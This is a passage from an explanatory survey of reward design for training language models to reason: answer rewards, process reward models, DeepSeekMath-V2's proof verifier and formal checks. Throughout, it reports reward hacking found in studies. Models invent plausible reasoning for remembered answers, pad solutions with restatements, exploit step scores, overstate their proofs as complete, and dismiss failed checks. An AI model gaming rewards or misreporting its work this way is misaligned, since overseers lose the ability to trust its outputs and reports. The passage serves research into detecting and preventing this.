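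Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A base model may have biases that lead to right answers by coincidence, and training would then reinforce those biases.

### Guessing on multiple choice

Schumann and Riezler (2025) studied guessing directly in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*. They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate exceeds that of random guessing. When few of a model's attempts reached the right option, probably none of them contained sound reasoning.

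These lucky attempts get the most weight because GRPO rewards a correct answer more when few others in the group are correct. If only one of 32 rollouts is correct, its advantage is about +5.5, compared with +0.98 for each correct rollout if 16 are correct. But a model guessing blindly among five options would get about six of the 32 right, so a single success is no sign of skill.

The researchers trained Llama3 1B, a small model from Meta, on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five answer options. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For 200 questions from each test set, a language model judged whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound.

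| Test set | Answers correct, before → after | Correct answers with sound reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9% → 58.9% | 47.0% → 63.7% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 55.6% → 77.4% | 66.0% → 71.2% |
| MATH (competition problems, four options) | 45.1% → 62.5% | 45.7% → 46.3% |

Rewarding correct answers also improved the reasoning on AQuA and GSM8K, as Wen and colleagues would predict. On MATH, the model got many more answers right, but its correct answers were barely more likely than before to come from sound reasoning.

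Schumann and Riezler proposed multiplying each advantage by the estimated probability that the question is solvable. By their formula, one success in 32 attempts on a five-option question gives a probability of about 0.6%, so that success has almost no influence. Ten successes give about 95%. With this change, the share of correct MATH answers with sound reasoning rose to 50.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 62.6%. The method requires a known chance of guessing correctly, which open-ended questions don't have.

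### When a model can answer without its reasoning

A chain of thought can be free of errors and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties that an error check would miss.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) captures how much the answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to its eventual answer. CIR is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full chain:

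CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a model already assigns $54 a probability of 95% before it writes about the jacket, and that probability stays at 95% throughout, the CIR is 0.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the chain and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

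The Stanford-led team trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 tasks, including small sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it started to reason on those tasks. In a similar run with Llama3.2-3B, the model's entire reasoning on one logic puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the example format in its instructions.

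The team then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and final accuracy was five points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

The theorem helps to explain these results, which seem to contradict Wen and colleagues. If a model can answer just as well without sound reasoning, α and β are equal and both expected advantages are zero, so training does nothing to preserve the reasoning. On the hardest level of MATH, where the model needed to work problems out, answer-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Model size may also matter, because SR generally improved in the 7B version.

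Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model, before the usual reinforcement learning, on 64 examples of worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, CIR ended at around 0.4 and SR at around 0.65. The second was to add CIR or SR to the answer reward with a weight of 1. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained in a stricter test that removed any paraphrase of the question.

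### The policy cliff

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains mathematically why an answer reward allows invented justifications. Suppose that what designers want is

true reward = training reward + missing reward,

where the training reward checks the answer and the missing reward would value honest, valid reasoning. A policy that works out the price of the jacket and one that remembers $54 and then writes some plausible lines both earn 1 every time. Both are optimal for the training reward. If valid reasoning were worth another 1, the honest policy would earn 2 and the other only 1. Xu calls a policy that maximizes an incomplete reward in this way a "clever slacker".

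Xu also proves that when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either the only best choice, which is the "cliff" in the paper's title. A bonus of 0.01 for valid reasoning would make the honest policy the only optimal one. In practice, GRPO can turn such small differences into large updates, as with R1's language score in groups where every answer is correct.

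The same result means that a designer can accidentally break the tie in favour of bad reasoning. Xu recommends a small length penalty to select the most efficient of several equally accurate solutions. But the penalty favours the invented justification if it is shorter than the real derivation.

Xu's results and those of Wen and colleagues can both be right, because Xu describes policies that have already reached the maximum reward, while Wen and colleagues describe the direction of training before that point. Training favours sound reasoning while it succeeds more often than the alternatives, but stops favouring it once a shortcut works equally well. Xu notes that the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model also breaks ties between optimal policies by favouring the one closest to that model, which helps only if the reference model already reasoned well.

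### Using process scores to choose what to learn from

Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer can separate solutions that would otherwise earn the same reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding the average score from a step-by-step process reward model, with a weight of 0.8, to the answer reward. The policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised the average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this blended reward reached 47.3% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when trained using GRPO with the answer reward alone.

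Their alternative, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), keeps the process score out of the reward and uses it to decide which rollouts the policy learns from:

1. The policy writes more solutions than it needs, and the process reward model scores their steps.
2. PROF separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones and ranks the correct ones by average step score, with a penalty for solutions that have only one step or too many.
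3. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest scores. One version picks incorrect solutions at random, and another keeps those with the weakest reasoning.
4. The policy trains on the remaining solutions with the ordinary answer reward.

PROF keeps the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions as equal as possible. If six of eight rollouts are correct and training uses four, PROF keeps the two best-scoring correct ones and both incorrect ones. If PROF discards a solution that reached the right answer by luck, training neither rewards nor punishes it.

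Ye and colleagues give an example of a solution they want to discard. The problem is to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify the one counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model weighs the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The two sides should differ even if all four coins were genuine, so its deductions from the result don't follow. It still gives the correct answer, 2.

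Correct answers with flawed reasoning were common before training. Claude, Anthropic's model, found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct responses in a sample of 2,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct responses, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is useful but far from precise.

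PROF raised average accuracy from GRPO's 49.9% to 51.7% for the 7B model and from 37.2% to 40.2% for a 1.5B model, using the better version of PROF for each. For Llama-3.2-3B, filtering only the correct solutions raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.4%, but filtering both correct and incorrect solutions lowered it to 22.7%. The process reward model was trained on Qwen's solutions, which may be why its scores were less reliable for Llama. PROF also needs more computation per update, though Ye and colleagues report that it still outperformed GRPO when both used the same amount of computation.

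PROF improved the reasoning itself only slightly more than GRPO did. Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test responses from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model, compared with 26.3% for the base model. The responses may have come from different problems, but the drop suggests that the answer reward accounted for most of the improvement, as Wen and colleagues would expect.

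## Step scores: a valid step is not always a useful one

PROF ranked solutions by step scores from a process reward model. Researchers train such a model on a large set of example steps, each labeled good or bad. In early 2023, "good" meant that a person found the step correct and reasonable. By the end of that year, it could also mean that the step often led to the right answer, and in 2024, that the step improved the chance of reaching the right answer. Many steps are good under one definition but not another, and a policy trained on the scores learns whichever definition its designers chose.

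### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label each step of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was subtly misleading or "a poor suggestion that is technically still valid". The neutral label let researchers decide later whether to count these steps as good or bad, and therefore whether a good step has to help or only has to be valid.

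The OpenAI team released its 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as the PRM800K dataset. Human labelling is expensive, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful per solution. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution.

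The finished reward model scored up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the highest-scoring solution was right 72.9% of the time. On the same questions, a reward model trained only on final answers reached 63.8%, and a majority vote among the solutions reached 61.3%.

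OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents process supervision as good for safety as well, because rewarding each step directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiments did not test that claim, since Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and used the reward model only to choose among them. The model never trained on the scores, so it had no opportunity to learn how to exploit them.

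### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed people from the process by defining the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that point eight times and checked the eight answers. They considered two versions of the label:

- soft label = correct continuations ÷ all continuations
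- hard label = 1 if any continuation is correct, and 0 otherwise.

If three of the eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The method needs only problems with known answers, and it produced labels for about 440,000 solutions. The team trained their reward model on the hard labels because they were simpler to implement.

Unlike the OpenAI team, they also used the scores for reinforcement learning, rewarding the model at the end of each step. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned reward model that scored only the outcome, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores added about two points on each benchmark.

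### What continuation labels measure

About a year later, Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build a process reward model with this recipe and got disappointing results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) traces the problem to a confusion between two kinds of model. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. A value model, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, predicts how likely the solution is to succeed from that step. Continuation labels describe future success, so a model that learns from them becomes a value model. The two judgements differ whenever the continuing model recovers from a wrong step or fails after a right one.

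The team trained process reward models on three kinds of label and tested each model in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the model picks one of eight solutions and is scored on whether its answer is right. In ProcessBench, a benchmark with human annotations, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines the model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones.

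| Source of the labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72B language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. The judge labels and continuation labels covered the same solutions, so they give the fairest comparison. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on continuation labels accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on judge labels accepted 95%. A likely reason is that the model writing the continuations often fails on hard problems even after a good step, so the step is labelled bad.

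The order is reversed on best-of-8, though the differences are small and none of the three models beat a simple majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain that this test looks only at answers, so a reward model can lose points for correctly marking down a right answer reached through a flawed step. They checked a sample of correct answers by hand and found more flawed reasoning on harder problems. They also tested models on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. A model trained on Wang and colleagues' public data caught 3.8% of these errors on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

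The meaning of the label also affects how to combine step scores into one score for a solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct. If each is the chance of future success, multiplying them counts nearly the same chance repeatedly. For models trained on continuations, using the last step's score worked better than multiplying.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and training on that 40% gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7B model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5 and scored 67.6% on best-of-8, beating the majority vote.

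### Rewarding progress

A team from Google and Carnegie Mellon University had already questioned whether validity was the right target for training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to discovering an answer. They also reject the raw chance of success, because it gives a step credit for the position that the solution had already reached. Their alternative is to reward the change:

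progress = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step).

Here Q is the chance that a second policy, called the prover, reaches the right answer from that point. They use progress alongside the outcome reward, so that each step receives

step reward = the policy's own chance of success after the step + α × progress,

where α sets the weight of the progress term.

Suppose that a solution to a hard algebra problem has reached a point from which the prover would succeed half the time. The next step could be one of these:

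- The policy restates the question. The chance of success stays at 0.5.
- It makes a valid substitution that leads to an equation the prover can rarely solve. The chance falls to 0.2.
- It chooses a good method but copies a number wrongly. The prover usually notices and repairs the slip, so the chance rises to 0.6.

The table shows what each label would pay if the prover also wrote the eight continuations.

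| Next step | Valid? | Human label | Hard label | Soft label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | Neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Substitution into a dead end | Yes | Neutral or positive | Usually 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Slip that the prover repairs | No | Negative | 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

The hard label barely distinguishes the three steps, because even from the dead end, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 83% of the time. The soft label ranks the steps by usefulness but gives each a positive score, including 0.5 for a restatement that achieves nothing. Progress scores the restatement at zero and the dead end below zero. Only the human label marks the slip as an error.

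A policy can exploit the soft label by adding steps. Ten restatements would score 10 × 0.5 = 5, although their total progress would be 0. Over a whole solution, the progress terms add up to the prover's final chance of success minus its initial one, regardless of the number of steps. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the policy learned to begin solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". It never found the higher-reward strategy of solving the problem.

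#### Why the prover has to be a different model

If the prover is the policy itself, adding the progress term gives an update equivalent to the one from the outcome reward alone, because ordinary reinforcement learning already favours steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. A very weak prover fails from almost every position and a very strong one succeeds from almost every position, so progress is close to zero for good and bad steps alike.

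One way to adjust the prover's strength is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

If a useful step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2, progress with one attempt is 0.10. With four attempts, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so progress is 0.25. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1, so progress falls to 0.03. In the team's search experiments with a 2B model, four attempts also worked better than two or 32.

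Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one update. The bound rises when the prover's progress varies more among the steps the policy might take, and falls when the prover and the policy rank those steps in conflicting ways. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy it helps. In search, a 9B model from Google's Gemma 2 family was a better prover for the 27B model than the 27B model itself. In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover gave the best results for both the 2B and the 9B policy. The policies soon became stronger than their fixed provers during training, but the benefit continued.

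On MATH, reinforcement learning with progress rewards reached a final accuracy more than 7 percentage points higher than training with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to match it. Searching through possible steps with the progress scores was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and took 1.5 to 5 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. These gains are large compared with the one or two points from earlier automatic step scores, though the models are old and small by current standards.

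Estimating progress from continuations is impractical for software agents, whose actions may be slow or irreversible. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids continuations by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a step before and after reinforcement learning. It derives the step's advantage from the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The experiments used these advantages to choose among attempts and to locate failures.

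### Multiplying validity by potential

Progress still pays for the slip in the example, because the prover repairs it. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, tried to reward both properties by multiplying two scores:

reward = probability that the steps so far are correct × chance of reaching the right answer.

They trained one model on PRM800K, counting neutral steps as correct, and another on Wang and colleagues' continuation labels. Both models then labelled the same set of solutions, and a third model was trained on those labels to predict both scores at once. If the correctness scores were perfectly accurate, multiplying the two scores would give 0.5 for the restatement, 0.2 for the dead end and 0 for the slip. Multiplication removes the reward for the slip but still rewards idle steps, because the second score is the chance of success rather than the change in it.

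On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels had an F1 of 57.5, and the one trained on continuations had 25.3. Multiplying the two models' step scores raised the F1 to 63.0, which is surprising given how badly the second model did alone. The jointly trained model reached 65.5. The two kinds of label evidently contain different information.

The results for choosing among 64 solutions were less consistent. When Mistral-7B generated the solutions, the joint model chose correctly on 52.6% of problems, compared with 47.2% for either of the original models. With solutions from DeepSeekMath-Instruct-7B, the product scored 62.2%, slightly below the 62.6% from the joint model's correctness score alone. With solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct-7B, the strongest of the three generators, the product scored 82.4%, below the 84.0% from a majority vote. Choosing among finished solutions also puts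 much less optimization pressure on a score than training does.

### Do step rewards still help?

Training on step scores alone can produce a model that earns high rewards but rarely reaches the correct answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems using only the scores of a process reward model. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The near-perfect scores for wrong solutions matter more than the low accuracy, since a model this small would struggle with AIME under any reward. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style.

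How the policy cheated depended on what the scores measured. A reward model that estimated the chance of success led to elaborate but flawed reasoning. The Qwen team's model, which looks for the first error, led to short text with almost no content. In that case a solution's reward was the score of its worst step, so a policy could do well by avoiding any step that might be wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The experiments suggest that the type of cheating depended more on the pattern of the labels than on how the reward model was trained.

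More accurate step scores may not solve this. *PRPO* (2026) argues that even perfectly estimated step scores are unsafe as the only reward when training uses relative advantages, because scores that rise and fall within a solution send conflicting signals. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a small exception: a 0.5B model solved more school word problems when trained with step rewards alone than with answer rewards alone, though fewer of its solutions were logically consistent.

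Most recent methods therefore keep the answer check, and *VeriGate* asks how to add step scores without losing its reliability. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and these steps made up 34% of the solution on average. An ordinary answer reward discourages those correct steps along with the mistake.

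Their method gives every step of a correct solution a value of 1. In an incorrect solution, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. A step's advantage is its value minus the group average. Suppose a group has four solutions, one correct and three that each go wrong a third of the way through. The solutions average 1, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, so the group average is 0.375. Steps in the correct solution then have an advantage of +0.625. In the failed solutions, the steps before the first error have +0.125 and the rest have −0.375. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the same subtraction would give those early steps −0.25.

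The method outperformed both answer-only training and earlier uses of step scores on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To test whether the good openings were useful in themselves, the researchers had the model continue from the correct part of its failed attempts. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model had failed in all 32 original attempts but succeeded at least once when continuing from one of these openings. This result may overstate the openings' value, because the model made 32 new attempts from each one and so had many more chances to succeed.

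*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the work on progress rewards, tested a related idea on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the same model scored each new attempt for partial progress by comparing it with a human-written solution that the policy never saw. One version of the reward scored the attempt as a whole, while another scored it at several points and rewarded the change from each point to the next. The policy then trained with an ordinary answer reward.

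| First stage of training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| Partial credit, whole attempt | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| Partial credit, step by step | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

Partial credit improved results on all four competition benchmarks, but scoring each step beat scoring the whole attempt on only one of them. The gain seems to come mainly from distinguishing between failed attempts, which an answer reward scores equally. The judge also depended heavily on the human solution. Its average error rate on mathematics problems was 18% with the right solution to compare against and 39% with none. In programming, where tests are a dependable check, an 8B model scored 55.0% after answer-only training and 41.9% after training with partial credit for whole attempts.

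Step rewards may be more useful for tasks with many separate actions. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent did better with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards alone, it stopped improving after about 200 training steps, by which point its attempts had become much less varied.

None of this shows that step rewards help in the largest training runs. The experiments on good openings and partial credit used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek decided against learned step rewards for R1 because of reward hacking. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes rewarding a language model through automatic checks alone, to avoid a learned reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal.

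*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a reward model on both step labels and final outcomes. Increasing the share of outcome data from 50% to 90% raised the accuracy of policies later trained on the model's scores from about 63.2% to 65.8%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses no step labels. Its model checks each step of a solution and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct, and its reward depends only on whether that prediction is right. Careful checks lead to better predictions, so training reinforces them, much as one would expect from Wen and colleagues' theorem. A 4B model trained this way learned to find errors well from only 3,200 solutions.

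Formal proof checkers do not fully settle which steps are valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates the steps of a written proof into Lean, a computer-checkable language, and labels a step as wrong if the check fails. One correct step failed because the translation named a theorem in a form that Lean's library did not accept. The Lean labels also mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a true statement that is not fully justified can be an error in LeanPRM but acceptable in ProcessBench.

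## DeepSeekMath-V2: scoring whole proofs, and what a correct proof may lack

Many math problems require a proof rather than a number. One example is "Prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n." The problem already contains the conclusion, so every attempt can end with the same true sentence. An answer check would give them all full marks, so the policy would learn nothing.

DeepSeek built a system for such problems in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. The team therefore had to train a judge before it could train a model to write proofs.

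### Training the judge

The judge, or verifier, is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the proof's flaws and gives it a score. It has no reference solution to compare against. The scale has three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

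Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even. Factoring it as n(n + 1) and noting that one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even deserves a 1. Writing only "n² + n = n(n + 1), which is even" leaves out the reason and might get 0.5. Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and then asserting the general rule gets 0.

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

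verifier reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|).

The format term is 1 if the response contains both a summary of flaws and a score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored at 0 earns 0.5.

This reward has the weakness of any answer check. If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier can earn full marks by also giving it 0, even if it overlooked the real error and invented another. Shao and colleagues responded with meta-verification, in which a second model reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the flaws it lists exist and justify the score. They trained this second model on analyses that experts had marked, and then multiplied its mark into the verifier's reward:

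verifier reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis.

Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier gets no reward for a correct score if the analysis behind it has a quality mark of 0. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for high marks from the same meta-verifier, so the real improvement may be smaller.

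### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's score could have served as the whole reward for the model that writes the proofs. But the team also wanted that model, the generator, to find and repair its own mistakes. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

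R = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

self-assessment score = (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the self-assessment.

The proof score comes from the verifier, and the quality mark from meta-verification. The table shows the rewards this formula gives if the verifier scores every proof correctly and an accurate self-assessment gets full marks for quality.

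| Proof | Generator's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gap | Reports the gap | 0.62 |
| Minor gap | Claims to be complete | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Reports the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Claims to be complete | 0 |

For a given proof, the generator always gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for hiding it. But a failed proof whose flaws are reported still scores lower than a nearly complete proof falsely described as correct, so the generator can't score well by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws.

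The self-assessment matters most on problems that the generator can't yet solve. If all four attempts in a group fail, their proof scores are equal and the generator learns nothing from them. But if the generator admits the error in one attempt, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives that attempt an advantage of +1.5, the same as for a lone correct answer, even though the self-assessment has a low weight in the reward.

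However, this formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it discourages the generator from reporting flaws the verifier misses. Suppose the verifier fails to detect a small gap and scores a proof at 1. A generator that gives itself 0.5 because of the gap receives at most 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88, whereas one that claims the proof is complete could receive 1.00.

### Labelling harder proofs automatically

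As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed more time to find them. The team replaced much of this work with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. Where an analysis reports flaws, meta-verification examines it several times, and a majority must confirm the findings.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

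The newly labelled proofs then train a better verifier, which trains a better generator. The procedure depends on it being easier to confirm a reported flaw than to find one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team found in quality checks that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

Running more analyses helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, they will all miss it about 53% of the time. If the verifier never recognises a kind of error, the procedure labels proofs containing it as complete, and retraining on those labels further trains the verifier to accept such proofs.

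### Competition results, and the year that followed

For the hardest problems, the finished model searched for a proof in rounds. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a revised proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search continued for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 analyses.

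Experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 easier problems in a single attempt, but their own verifier graded those proofs.

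AI systems have since gone far beyond competition problems. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system had got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November, Anthropic's AI proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in complexity theory.

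### Formal proof as a reward

Many of these recent proofs come with a version in Lean, the formal language that *LeanPRM* used to label steps. If a proof compiles in Lean, its conclusion follows from its premises, so Lean is a much stronger verifier than DeepSeek's language model, which can miss errors. Models trained to write formal proofs were already strong in 2025, when Seed-Prover solved five of the six Olympiad problems.

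A Lean reward confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out that Lean could verify a different theorem from the one intended. A designer who uses Lean as a reward should set the statement in advance, because a policy that writes its own could learn to prove something easier. The prose version of a proof can also differ from the formal one, so a reader may be following an argument that Lean never checked.

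Lean also accepts clear and obscure proofs alike. A three-line proof that n² + n is even and a 300-line proof with dozens of pointless detours would both compile and earn a reward of 1. DeepSeek's verifier does score exposition to some extent, because it takes off marks for omitted details.

#### Formal checks inside ordinary reasoning

Most reasoning is not written in a formal language. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model alternate between ordinary sentences and short programs that test them. An interpreter runs each program, and the model reads the result before continuing.

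In one of their examples, Alice scored higher than both Bob and Charlie, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. Asked whether Bob or Diana did better, a model reasoning only in words chose Diana. A logic solver can find a counterexample in which the order from highest to lowest is Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie, so the facts don't determine which of them did better.

The researchers first measured how often such errors occur. Formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with correct answers and 52.4% of those in solutions with wrong answers. Some of the disproved steps may have been sound, because translating a sentence into logic can introduce errors.

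They first trained the model to imitate about 14,000 examples of the mixed format, and then used GRPO with a reward that sorts responses into tiers:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fatal failure, such as endless repetition or more than six calls to the interpreter | −8 |
| Invalid format, such as a missing tag or no readable answer | −6 |
| Valid format, wrong answer | −3 to −2 |
| Valid format, correct answer | 2.6 to 4 |

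Cao and colleagues list the penalties as −8 and −6, although the constants they give add up to −6 and −4. The order of the tiers is the same either way. A well-formed wrong answer always scores higher than a correct answer in the wrong format, whereas an equally weighted sum would score them the same. This is reasonable early in training, when a model is still learning a complicated format, but it means correctness affects the score only for responses that pass the format checks.

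The last part of the reward, "logical correctness", is misleadingly named. It compares the final answer with the reference and doesn't use the solver's results. If the solver disproves three steps and the model ignores those results but still reaches the right answer, the response can earn full marks. The formal checks affect the reward only by helping the model get answers right.

A model can also disregard the result of a check. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The expected answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. The model wrote an overcomplicated program, received the result "DISPROVED", gave reasons to dismiss it and answered 81, which isn't a cube.

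That failure came from an early version of the method, which required a formal verdict after every part of the reasoning. The model even used the solver to confirm that A + B = C when it could have added the numbers itself. Letting it calculate directly and use formal checks only for logical steps greatly improved its mathematics scores.

The final 7B model averaged 51.9 points on six benchmarks of logic, mathematics and science. The best comparison model that reasoned only in text scored 47.0, and the best one that could run code scored 49.4. The 14B model scored 58.6, compared with 51.3 for the best text-only model. On AIME 2024, though, the code-running model scored 41.0% and the 7B model with formal checks scored only 20.8%, so calculation was more useful than logical checking on those problems.

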